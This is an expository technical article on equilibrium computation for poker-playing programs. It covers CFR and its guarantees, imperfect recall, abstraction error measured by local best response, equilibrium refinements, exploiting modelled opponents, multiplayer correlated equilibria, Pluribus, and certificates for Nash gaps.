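In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the value of the game on average, even against an opponent who knows the strategy. In Kuhn poker, for example, player two could publish an equilibrium strategy and still win at least 1/18 of a chip per hand on average. Equilibrium play is therefore a good choice against strong or unknown opponents, but against weak ones it can win much less than a strategy that exploits their mistakes.

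### Choosing among equilibria

Many games have more than one equilibrium, and two players who solve the same game separately may find different ones. In a two-player zero-sum game this does no harm, because their strategies still form an equilibrium together. This property is called interchangeability. Suppose $(\sigma_1, \sigma_2)$ and $(\tau_1, \tau_2)$ are both equilibria of a game with value $v$. Player one's strategy $\sigma_1$ earns at least $v$ against any opponent, and player two's strategy $\tau_2$ holds any opponent to at most $v$. When $\sigma_1$ is played against $\tau_2$, player one gets exactly $v$ and neither player can gain by deviating, so $(\sigma_1, \tau_2)$ is also an equilibrium.

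In Kuhn poker, player one can bluff with the jack with any probability α from 0 to 1/3, provided they bet the king with probability 3α and call with the queen with probability α + 1/3. Each of these strategies forms an equilibrium with player two's only equilibrium strategy, and all have the same worst-case expected payoff.

A player still has to take the whole strategy from one equilibrium. The reduced searches of Kuhn poker combined parts of two, betting the king as if α were 1/3 and calling with the queen as if α were 0.

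### Opposed payoffs and correct averages

Interchangeability can fail when the players' interests are not strictly opposed. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are in equilibrium if both keep left or if both keep right, but they crash if they follow different equilibria. Even poker stops being zero-sum if the house takes a percentage of each pot, because the players' combined loss then depends on how they bet.

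For CFR, the guarantee also applies only to the reach-weighted average strategy, not to the strategy from the last iteration.

### When a player forgets

Without perfect recall, randomising at each decision can be worse than choosing a complete plan at random. In a game that Lanctot describes, player one secretly picks left or right. Player two then picks twice, forgetting the first pick before making the second, and wins 4 if both picks match player one's. If player two tosses a coin beforehand and plans either two lefts or two rights, they win 2 on average. If they randomise separately at each pick, they can guarantee an average of only 1, because their two picks often differ.

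CFR can also get stuck. In another of Lanctot's games, chance picks one of four equally likely situations, which form two pairs. Player one knows the pair but not the situation, and either stops for 0 or continues. The opponent sees everything. In one situation of each pair, the opponent can end the game and take a small amount ξ from player one. In the other, the opponent would lose ξ by ending it. If the game goes on, player one chooses left or right, having forgotten the pair.

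After two rounds of CFR, the opponent ends the game whenever that is to its advantage and otherwise lets it continue. Left then wins 1 with the first pair and loses 1 with the second, and right does the reverse. CFR leaves the player's own reach probability out of the regrets, so both pairs count equally and left and right look equally good. Continuing therefore seems to lose on average, player one always stops, and the strategies never change again. Yet player one could gain (1 − ξ)/4 per game by continuing only with the second pair and then always choosing right. CFR doesn't find this plan because the plan requires two changes at once, and neither helps by itself.

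Forgetting causes trouble even without an opponent. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver on a road with three identical exits who cannot remember how many they have passed. The first two exits are worth nothing, the third is worth 10, and driving past all three is worth 1. If the driver continues with probability $c$ at each exit, the expected payoff is $10c^2 - 9c^3$. The best choice is $c = 20/27$, which earns about 1.83.

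Always taking the first exit earns 0, but the driver cannot do better by changing their action just once, since they would then take the worthless second exit. Strategies that pass this weaker test are called first-order optima. Finding the best strategy is NP-hard in general, and a leading commercial solver solved only tiny problems.

Tewolde and colleagues therefore compared methods for finding first-order optima on 61 problems. Regret matching and its variants were consistently faster than projected gradient descent, a standard optimisation method, often by orders of magnitude, and their solutions were at least as good. So regret matching is still useful when a player forgets, but it no longer guarantees the best strategy.

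CFR's guarantee can still hold when players forget some information. In a dice version of poker, each player rolls one die before each of two betting rounds, and the higher total wins. Lanctot proved that the guarantee holds in this game if players forget the first roll and remember only the total. If the payoffs depend slightly on what the players forget, the bound on average regret no longer falls to zero, but the remaining error is proportional to the difference in payoffs.

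Strictly, the guarantee applies to averages kept for the full game, but storing them uses up the memory that forgetting was meant to save. In tests on two small games, keeping averages only for the reduced game made almost no difference to exploitability.

### Solving a simplified game

An equilibrium of a simplified game can be highly exploitable in the real one. Suppose a program solves Kuhn poker but treats the queen and the king as the same hand, each winning half the time against the other. A player with a high card should then always call a bet, because calling wins 2 against a jack and breaks even against another high card. Bluffing with the jack is therefore pointless.

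Player two's resulting strategy has zero exploitability in the simplified game. In the real game, it never bluffs with the jack and always calls with the queen, the same two mistakes that determinization produces, so its exploitability is again 2/9 of a chip per hand.

Large poker programs made the same kind of error. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, measured it with a method they call local best response. The method needs access to the strategy under test and works as follows:

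1. Start with every possible opponent hand equally likely.
2. After each opponent action, multiply the probability of each hand by how often the strategy takes that action with that hand, then rescale the probabilities to add up to one.
3. For each available action, calculate how often the strategy would fold, and assume that otherwise both players check or call until the end.
4. Choose the action with the highest expected payoff.

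These steps produce a legal strategy, so its average winnings cannot exceed those of a true best response and are a lower bound on how much an opponent can win. The table shows the results in thousandths of a big blind per hand; on this scale, a player who always folds loses 750.

| Options for local best response | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 | Program without card grouping |
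|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call, all rounds | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Also pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

The first four programs had all competed in the Annual Computer Poker Competition, and each could lose at least four times as much as a player who always folds. Most of the loss appeared with only pot-sized and all-in bets. The programs' simplified games almost always included these bets, so the main cause was the grouping of similar hands.

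The last program treated every hand separately but had solved a game with only those two bet sizes. Within that game, a true best response won 90 thousandths of a big blind per hand against it. Local best response, allowed 56 bet sizes, won 2,403. When the program converted unfamiliar bets to familiar ones at random, instead of always choosing the nearest, local best response still won about 1,981.

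Simplification doesn't always cause this much damage, but a finer simplified game doesn't guarantee a better strategy in the real one. Searching during play, as Libratus and DeepStack do, reduces both errors.

### Weak opponents

Equilibrium play often gains nothing from an opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move at random with equal probability wins nothing on average against an opponent who always chooses rock. Similarly, player one's equilibrium strategies in Kuhn poker win nothing extra against a player two who never bluffs.

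Some mistakes do cost the opponent chips, and how many can depend on which equilibrium the player uses. Suppose player two otherwise plays the equilibrium strategy but always calls a bet with the jack. Player one then gains an extra α/2 of a chip per hand, all of it from bets with the king. If player two instead always bets the queen after a check, player one gains an extra (1 − 3α)/6 of a chip per hand, all of it from hands where player one checked the king. The equilibrium with α = 1/3 therefore gains the most from the first mistake and nothing from the second, while the one with α = 0 does the reverse.

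Different algorithms tend to find different equilibria. Leal (2026), in *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, compared CFR and related algorithms with R-NaD, the self-play method behind DeepNash. R-NaD uses an update like that of magnetic mirror descent but regularly replaces the reference strategy with the current one. If the initial reference strategy gives every action equal probability, R-NaD tends towards the most random equilibrium. In 162 random games with one simultaneous decision, R-NaD found that equilibrium every time, while CFR+ found a less random one in 94% of them.

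In Kuhn poker, the most random equilibrium has α = 0.201. R-NaD reached α = 0.180 and CFR+ reached 0.068. In *The Curvature Shadow*, Leal (2026) found that weakening the pull towards the reference roughly halved R-NaD's distance from the most random equilibrium, but weakening it too far made the method unstable.

Leal also tested the two Kuhn poker strategies against opponents who folded or called too often. R-NaD's strategy never did worse than the other, but its advantage was at most 0.018 chips per hand. This ranking doesn't hold for every mistake. By the formulas above, α = 0.180 wins about 0.056 more than α = 0.068 against a player who always calls with the jack, and about 0.056 less against one who always bets the queen after a check.

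A user who expects a certain kind of mistake can choose an equilibrium with that mistake in mind. Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, started R-NaD's reference at a chosen equilibrium in five small games. R-NaD finished close to the chosen equilibrium, with an average error of 0.007 in the probability that identified it. The error was larger in one game when the chosen equilibrium was near the edge of the range.

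### Play after a mistake

Suppose player one can end a game for 0 or let it continue, in which case player two chooses between winning 5 and winning nothing. Player one should end the game, but "win nothing" is still an equilibrium strategy for player two because player one gains nothing by continuing. If player one continues by mistake, that strategy gives up 5. Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2017) use a similar example in *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* to explain that after a large mistake, equilibrium play may give back everything the opponent has lost, since it only has to guarantee the value of the game.

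The usual remedy is to assume that players sometimes make mistakes, or "tremble". Each action gets a small minimum probability, and the solution is the limit of the equilibria as this minimum shrinks to zero. If player one continues even one time in a thousand, player two does better by taking the 5. Equilibria that pass such a test are called refinements, and the tests differ in which mistakes they include.

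| Refinement | Mistakes it allows for |
|---|---|
| Extensive-form perfect | Later mistakes by either player, including one's own |
| Quasi-perfect | Later mistakes by the opponent only |
| One-sided quasi-perfect | Mistakes by one fallible player, while the other is fully rational |
| Extensive-form proper | Mistakes by either player, with worse ones much rarer |
| Observable perfect | Mistakes that everyone can see |

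*Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (2022) introduced the last of these. The choice between them can change the recommended move. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) gives an example in which a player can take a payoff of 1 now, or continue and then choose between 1 and 0. A player who allows for their own future mistakes takes the 1 now, while one who considers only the opponent's mistakes is indifferent between taking it and continuing.

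Ganzfried gives an exact polynomial-time algorithm for extensive-form proper equilibria, and such algorithms already existed for the other refinements in the table. These algorithms rely on linear programming, which Kroer and colleagues consider impractical beyond about 10⁸ nodes. The tiny minimum probabilities can also make calculations numerically unstable.

For larger games, *Regret Minimization in Behaviorally-Constrained Zero-Sum Games* (2017) adapts regret minimisation so that each action has a fixed minimum probability. This minimum can force players to make losing moves. If player two in Kuhn poker has to call with the jack at least 1% of the time, they lose an extra 0.01 chips on average whenever they face a bet with that card. Kroer and colleagues used the same kind of minimum with a different iterative method. Their method greatly improved play at rarely reached information sets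 and converged about as fast as ordinary equilibrium solvers.

Equilibrium refinements can help in practice when payoffs are nearly opposed. In *Strategy Effectiveness of Game-Theoretical Solution Concepts in Extensive-Form General-Sum Games*, Čermák, Bošanský and Gatti (2015) tested several kinds of strategy in small random games against imperfect opponents, including a model of human error. CFR strategies usually did best, even though they were learned only through self-play. Quasi-perfect equilibria came close when one player's gain was mostly the other's loss, but did worse as the players' interests became more aligned.

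The same issue affects safe search. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) gives a version of Matching Pennies in which player one wins 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, but can also forfeit and lose 1. Suppose player one's blueprint forfeits half the time and otherwise chooses heads. This blueprint is an equilibrium strategy in the gadget game if player two never enters the subgame, even though forfeiting is always a mistake.

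The solution makes player two enter with a small probability, so player one always loses something by forfeiting. It involves only one extra decision on each path through the gadget game, so it adds little computation. The resulting strategy is still provably no more exploitable than the blueprint, and the change reduced exploitability by more than 50% in some cases in standard test games.

### Exploiting a known opponent

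Refinements still guard against every opponent. A player who has a good model of a particular opponent can win more by accepting some risk. Playing a best response to the model wins the most if the model is right, but can lose heavily if it is wrong.

A restricted Nash response assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability $p$ and otherwise plays as well as possible against the player. The player doesn't know which case applies, and CFR solves the combined game. According to Lanctot, the resulting strategies give the best available trade-off between exploiting the model and being exploitable.

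Suppose we model a rock-paper-scissors opponent as always choosing rock. If $p$ is below 1/3, the restricted Nash response is still the even mix. If $p$ is between 1/3 and 2/3, the response is rock one third of the time and paper two thirds of the time. This wins 2/3 per round against the model and loses at most 1/3 per round to anyone else. Above 2/3, the response is always paper, which wins every round against the model and loses every round to an opponent who switches to scissors. The right $p$ depends on how reliable the model is and how quickly the opponent could adapt.

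### How to test a strategy

Any test has to cover the strategy as the program will actually play it, including any rounding of probabilities or conversion of bet sizes. A practical procedure is:

1. **Check the game.** List every difference between the solved game and the real one, such as grouped hands, missing bet sizes or fees. Any exploitability calculated in the solved game leaves out these differences.
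2. **Calculate an exact best response in the real game if possible.** Li and Huang put the cost at one pass through the tree per player, about as much as one round of a solver that stores its strategy in a table.
3. **Otherwise, look for a lower bound.** Run local best response with several sets of bets and starting rounds, or train an opponent against the fixed strategy. Report the largest loss found.
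4. **Test the test.** Run the same search on a strategy whose exploitability is known, to see how much it misses.
5. **State how the strategy was chosen.** Li and Huang criticise a benchmark that reports the best of about 19 versions saved during training without stating this rule. Users who keep the last version may get a worse result.

The fourth step matters because local best response is short-sighted, so a low or negative result is not evidence that a strategy is safe. With 200 big blinds per player, a strategy that always calls can lose about 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response won only 34 when it could bet in every round, because it went all in as soon as it was slightly ahead. It won 49 when it waited until the last two rounds to bet. Against the program without card grouping, it lost 536 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while a true best response limited to the same bets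 won 90.

Match results are no substitute for measuring how much a program could lose to an opponent who targets its weaknesses. In the 2016 competition, each match between the top three programs was decided by less than 0.024 big blinds per hand. Two of those programs, Slumbot and Act1, could each lose more than 3 big blinds per hand to an opponent who targeted their weaknesses. Slumbot beat Act1 in their match, although local best response won more from Slumbot than from Act1.

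## What the method yields with three or more players or opposed and shared interests

CFR can also run in games with more than two players, or with players whose interests partly coincide. Each player's average regret still falls to zero, because the regret bounds hold whatever the other players do, but the average strategies may no longer form an equilibrium.

### Where the zero-sum argument breaks

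The zero-sum proof uses a single average payoff for both players, since one player's gain is the other's loss. In other games each player has a separate average payoff, which may be higher than the player would earn if everyone played their average strategies. The following game is an example, with player one's payoff listed first in each cell.

| | Player two: A | Player two: B |
|---|---|---|
| Player one: A | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
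| Player one: B | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Suppose both players choose A in odd rounds and B in even rounds. Each earns 1.5 per round on average. If one player had always chosen A instead, the choices would have matched half the time, and that player would have averaged 1. Always choosing B would have averaged 0.5. Each player's regret is therefore −0.5 per round.

Each player's average strategy is an even mix of A and B. When the players use these strategies independently, their choices match only half the time and each earns 0.75. If the other player kept mixing, player one could raise this to 1 by always choosing A, and player two could do so by always choosing B. The averages record how often each player chose A, but not that both chose it in the same rounds.

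In *When Are We Near Nash?*, Li and Huang express this as an identity. Let $r_i$ be player $i$'s average regret, $\bar u_i$ the average payoff over the rounds and $\bar\sigma$ the pair of average strategies. In a two-player game, the most that player $i$ can gain by deviating from $\bar\sigma$ is

$$\text{gap}_i = r_i + \bigl(\bar u_i - u_i(\bar\sigma)\bigr).$$

By the definition of regret, the best fixed strategy would have earned $\bar u_i + r_i$, and it earns the same against the opponent's average strategy. Subtracting what $\bar\sigma$ earns gives the formula. In the example, the gap is −0.5 + (1.5 − 0.75) = 0.25, where the part in brackets is called the value correction. In a zero-sum game the two players' corrections cancel, so the sum of the gaps equals the sum of the regrets.

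Low regret allows alternating play but doesn't guarantee it. If two regret-matching players start with an even mix and update together, player one's probability of A is 0.5, 1, 0.25, 0.73 and 0.66 in the first five rounds and then stays close to 2/3. Player two's probability of B follows the same sequence. This is a Nash equilibrium, but each player earns only 2/3, less than in either of the equilibria where they always match.

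The players' average strategies may also never settle. Rock-paper-scissors stops being zero-sum if a win scores 1 and both a loss and a tie score 0, but its only equilibrium is still for each player to choose each move a third of the time. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012) proved in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* that under regret matching and similar rules, the average strategies either approach this equilibrium or keep moving around a fixed six-sided path.

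With three players, the opponents' choices can also be correlated. In an example from Li and Huang, player one can stay out and earn 0, or enter and earn 1 if players two and three choose different bits. Players two and three always earn 0. Suppose player one stays out for two rounds while the others choose 0 and 0, then 1 and 1. Entering would have earned nothing in either round, so nobody has any regret. But players two and three each have an even mix of 0 and 1 as their average strategy. If they played those averages independently, their bits would differ half the time, and player one would gain ½ in expectation by entering. The value correction is zero here, so the two-player identity does not account for any of this gain.

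### What low regret does guarantee

If every player has low regret, the record of their joint play is close to a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution μ over combinations of plans, one plan for each player. For every player $i$ and every fixed plan $\rho_i'$, it satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho\sim\mu}\bigl[u_i(\rho)\bigr] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\rho\sim\mu}\bigl[u_i(\rho_i', \rho_{-i})\bigr].$$

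We can imagine a mediator who draws a combination from μ and tells each player their own part. Before hearing it, each player chooses between following the mediator and committing to a fixed plan. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, nobody gains by committing. One example puts half the weight on both players choosing A and half on both choosing B. Following the mediator then earns 1.5 on average, while the best commitment earns 1.

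A coarse correlated equilibrium is a sensible target when the players share a signal, such as a traffic light. It can also describe players who keep learning from the same history, because that history correlates their actions as a mediator's signal would. If several companies' bidding programs all use no-regret rules and keep adapting to one another, the long-run record of their bids will be close to a coarse correlated equilibrium.

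It is a poor target for a program that will stop learning and then face new opponents. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, call the strategy that such a program keeps after learning its marginal strategy. They define that strategy's vulnerability as the most its payoff can fall, from what it earns against the other players' marginal strategies, if those players change theirs. In the game with A and B, player one's even mix earns 0.75 against player two's even mix and 0.5 if player two always chooses B, so its vulnerability is 0.25.

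Coarse correlated equilibrium can be weak even as a prediction. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk describe a coordination game in which each action has a duplicate that earns slightly less. Suppose two players each choose A or B and earn 1 each if they match, and either can also pay a pointless fee of 0.2. Paying the fee is strictly dominated, meaning that the same choice without the fee always earns more. But if the players alternate between A and B together and both pay every time, each earns 0.8. A player who switched to any fixed action would match half the time and earn at most 0.5, so the alternation is a coarse correlated equilibrium even though the players use only dominated actions. The same holds for any fee up to 0.5.

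Regret matching doesn't lead to that outcome. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk proved that it and related rules stop using strictly dominated actions in two-player games. This isn't true of every no-regret algorithm, although MacQueen and Wright say it is. For example, a rule could follow the alternating pattern, including the fee, for as long as the other player does, then switch permanently to Hedge after any deviation. It would have no regret against any opponent, but two copies of it would pay the fee forever.

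### Correlated equilibria in a game tree

A player who pays the fee would gain 0.2 per round by following the same pattern without paying. External regret misses this because it compares the player's results only with fixed actions. Swap regret allows the player to replace each action with a different one wherever it occurred:

$$\max_{\phi}\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_a p_t(a)\bigl(u_t(\phi(a)) - u_t(a)\bigr),$$

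where φ assigns a replacement to every action. If every player's swap regret falls to zero, their joint play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. Here the players may decide whether to deviate after hearing the mediator's recommendation. Internal regret allows only one action to be replaced and leads to the same equilibria.

In a game tree, a recommendation can cover a whole plan or a single decision, so there are more kinds of equilibrium. They differ in what a player knows when deciding whether to deviate.

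| Equilibrium | What the player knows |
|---|---|
| Coarse correlated | Nothing about the recommendations |
| Extensive-form coarse correlated | That play has reached the current information set |
| Extensive-form correlated | That, and the action recommended there |
| Correlated | The whole recommended plan, before play begins |

Each row gives the player more ways to deviate and so allows fewer equilibria. Bernhard von Stengel and Françoise Forges proposed the extensive-form correlated equilibrium in 2008. The mediator reveals each recommendation only when play reaches the decision it applies to, and a player who disobeys receives no more. The corresponding regret measures how much the player would have gained by disobeying a particular recommendation at a particular information set and playing as well as possible from there. In 2020 Andrea Celli and colleagues published learning rules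 that reach this equilibrium without handling swaps between complete plans, whose number can grow exponentially with the size of the game.

MacQueen and Wright note that ruling out gains from single-action changes doesn't guarantee a Nash equilibrium, even in two-player zero-sum games. Suppose a player can stay out and earn 0, or enter and then choose between earning 1 and losing 1. A player who stays out, and would choose to lose 1 after entering, gains nothing by changing either decision alone but would earn 1 by changing both. CFR avoids this problem because its counterfactual regrets leave out the player's own probability of reaching each decision.

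Using stronger notions of regret improves predictions of joint play, but it doesn't ensure that the players' average strategies form a Nash equilibrium. When both players alternate together between A and B, their joint play is already a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to play A knows that the other has been told the same and has no reason to deviate. If they instead play their average strategies independently, each can still gain 0.25 by deviating.

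### Why a Nash equilibrium is less useful here

Computing a Nash equilibrium directly avoids the problem with averages, but it is hard. Li and Huang cite proofs that this is PPAD-complete for two players with arbitrary payoffs and for three or more players, when the required precision is inverse-polynomial in the size of the game. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but no known algorithm solves all of them in polynomial time.

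Making the payoffs sum to zero doesn't help once there are three players. Brown and Sandholm point out in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) that any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a dummy player who makes no decisions and receives whatever balances the payoffs. They also report that the best algorithms guaranteed to find an equilibrium with more than two players could handle only a handful of strategies per player.

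Knowing an equilibrium may also be of little use to a player, because equilibrium strategies are no longer interchangeable. In the game with A and B, if each player plays their part of the equilibrium they prefer, both earn nothing.

Brown and Sandholm illustrate the same problem with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. The players are in equilibrium when they are evenly spaced, and there are infinitely many such arrangements because any rotation of one is another. If each player independently chooses an equilibrium and picks a point from it, the players will probably not be evenly spaced, and two may end up side by side.

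Programs trained by self-play have had this problem in practice. MacQueen and Wright give the example of DORA, a program for the seven-player board game Diplomacy. DORA did well against copies of itself but poorly against agents that played like humans. Programs for the cooperative card game Hanabi can likewise learn conventions that partners from another training run don't understand.

### Pluribus

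The strongest evidence that CFR can work anyway is Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm's six-player poker program. Their goal was to beat elite professionals consistently, not to reach any particular kind of equilibrium.

Pluribus computed its blueprint by playing against copies of itself with Monte Carlo CFR. It used linear discounting early on, and in 95% of iterations it skipped actions with extremely negative regret. The computation took eight days on one 64-core server and would have cost about \$144 at cloud prices of the time.

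After the first betting round, Pluribus searches during play. At the search's depth limit, each remaining player can choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand: the blueprint, or versions of it biased towards folding, calling or raising. If Pluribus plays too predictably before that point, the other players can exploit this through their choice of strategy.

Brown and Sandholm acknowledge in the *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) that this is a form of unsafe subgame solving. To reduce the risk, Pluribus starts each search at the beginning of the current betting round. It keeps its own past actions fixed but allows that the other players may have changed their strategies since the round began.

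Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two experiments. In one, it played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13. In the other, two professionals each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus. The copies had no information about which player was human, so they could not deliberately work together.

| Experiment | Pluribus's average win, thousandths of a big blind per hand | Standard error | One-tailed p-value |
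|---|---|---|---|
| One Pluribus, five professionals | 48 | 25 | 0.028 |
| Five copies, one professional | 32 | 15 | 0.014 |

Both results include a correction that removes much of the luck. They are good evidence that Pluribus was better than these players, although the margin is uncertain. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for the first experiment runs from about −1 to 97. In the second, the result against one of the two professionals was not statistically significant on its own.

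Brown and Sandholm also take the steady results over the 12 days as a sign that the professionals found no weakness to exploit, though the players had only 10,000 hands in which to look for one. They had instructions not to collude, so the experiment doesn't show how Pluribus would do against opponents who cooperate.

The one guarantee of CFR that still applies with six players is that it eventually stops using strictly dominated actions, including those that become dominated once others have been removed. This explains little of Pluribus's success, because only a very small fraction of the actions in full Texas hold'em are dominated, as *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) notes.

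### Measuring the gap in three-player poker

In small games we can calculate the Nash gap, the most that any one player could gain by deviating alone. Three-player Kuhn poker adds a fourth card, the ace, to the two-player game. *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) gives its size as 48 information sets and 601 nodes. CFR reached a Nash gap of 0.0045 in this three-player game.

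*Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) stresses that nothing guaranteed this result. Its method removes dominated actions, then solves the remaining game in under 2.5 seconds with a gap of about 10⁻¹⁷. For a game this small, an exact method is the better choice. The game still has infinitely many equilibria, so an exact solution doesn't show which one the other players will use.

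Three-player Leduc was once the standard example of CFR failing. In 2010 Nick Abou Risk and Duane Szafron reported that CFR's strategies had a gap of 0.130. MacQueen and Wright repeated the test and found a gap of at most 0.017 with CFR and 0.013 with CFR+. In Li and Huang's experiments, a version that combines discounting with prediction reduced the gap to about 0.000001. The large gap reported in 2010 was therefore due more to that particular computation than to the game.

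### Games that are nearly sums of two-player games

MacQueen and Wright propose an explanation based on polymatrix games, in which each player plays a separate two-player game against each of the others, using the same strategy in all of them, and adds up the results. If the players' total payoff is also constant, low regret is enough to make their average strategies an approximate Nash equilibrium. When each of the $n$ players has an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$, none can gain more than $n\varepsilon$ by deviating from their average strategy.

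The two-player identity holds for any number of players in a polymatrix game, because a fixed strategy's payoff depends on each opponent's average strategy separately, so correlation between opponents doesn't matter. Because the total payoff is constant, the value corrections add up to zero, and the players' gaps add up to the sum of their regrets, which is at most $n\varepsilon$. No gap can be negative, so each gap is also at most $n\varepsilon$.

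A player who follows a Nash equilibrium of such a game can still lose if two others change strategy together. In an example from MacQueen and Wright, player zero can relax or defend, and players one and two can each attack player zero or each other. If player zero relaxes, each player who attacks player zero takes 1 from them. If only one of the two attacks player zero, that attacker loses 1 to the other. Relaxing is part of an equilibrium in which players one and two attack each other, because neither of them gains by switching alone. If both switch to attacking player zero, each gains 1 and player zero loses 2, which defending would have prevented.

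To rule this out, the game needs a further property, subgame stability. Every equilibrium of the whole game must also be close to an equilibrium in each two-player part. If δ is the largest difference between the real payoffs and those of the polymatrix game, and γ is the most anyone can gain by deviating in one of its two-player parts, then a strategy's vulnerability is at most

$$(n-1)\gamma + 2\delta.$$

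Few games fit this description for every strategy, but it may be enough if they fit it for the strategies good players use. MacQueen and Wright trained strategies for three-player Leduc with CFR+ from different random starting points, then searched for a polymatrix game that matched the payoffs among those strategies. On average, δ was 0.009 and γ was 0.004, which gives a bound of 0.026. The bounds were about 2.5 times the vulnerability they measured when strategies from separate runs played each other. A toy version of Hanabi fitted much worse, as expected for a game where players rely on shared conventions.

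This plausibly explains why CFR does well in Leduc. The bound covers only opponents who also learned with CFR+, so an opponent with an unusual strategy could cause larger losses. Six-player hold'em is too large for the same test, and MacQueen and Wright offer their explanation of Pluribus's success only as a conjecture.

### Checking a particular solution

When no theorem covers a game in advance, one can still check the strategies a solver produces. Li and Huang build a certificate, an upper limit on the Nash gap, from totals the solver keeps as it runs. They start from the identity and replace the exact regret with CFR's sum of positive counterfactual regrets. They then add a term to account for alternating updates and, with three or more players, for correlation between opponents.

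They tested it on biased Leduc, a two-player version in which each player gets back less than half of their bet after a tie, so the payoffs no longer sum to zero. For each game they ran 16 solvers, calculated the certificate at 128 points during each run, and kept the strategies with the lowest certificate. They counted a game as solved if the true gap was at most 0.00001.

This solved 57 (89%) of the 64 games used to choose the solvers, then 59 (92%) and 57 (89%) of two new sets of 64. In every solved game, the certificate was below the threshold, which proved the result without a best-response calculation. Choosing by regret alone, without the value correction, solved only 49 of the first 64 games.

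The choice of solver also mattered. CFR+ and discounted CFR solved none of the first 64 games to this precision, although discounted CFR is the best-supported first choice for zero-sum poker. The best single solver, a stabilised form of predictive regret matching⁺, solved 80%. In a version of Goofspiel, all 16 solvers together solved only 62%, so running more solvers doesn't guarantee a solution.

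Like CFR's regret bound, the certificate can be far above the true value. It also saved no time in these small games. An exact gap calculation took 0.15 milliseconds, about the same as the certificate, and keeping the extra totals made each run about 28% longer. An exact calculation is the simpler check when it is feasible.

A small gap means only that no player can gain much by deviating while the others keep to the same solution. It doesn't measure how a strategy performs against opponents who have learned a different solution. A user can test this as MacQueen and Wright did in Leduc, by training several times from different starting points, playing strategies from separate runs in the same game, and recording the largest drop in any player's payoff.
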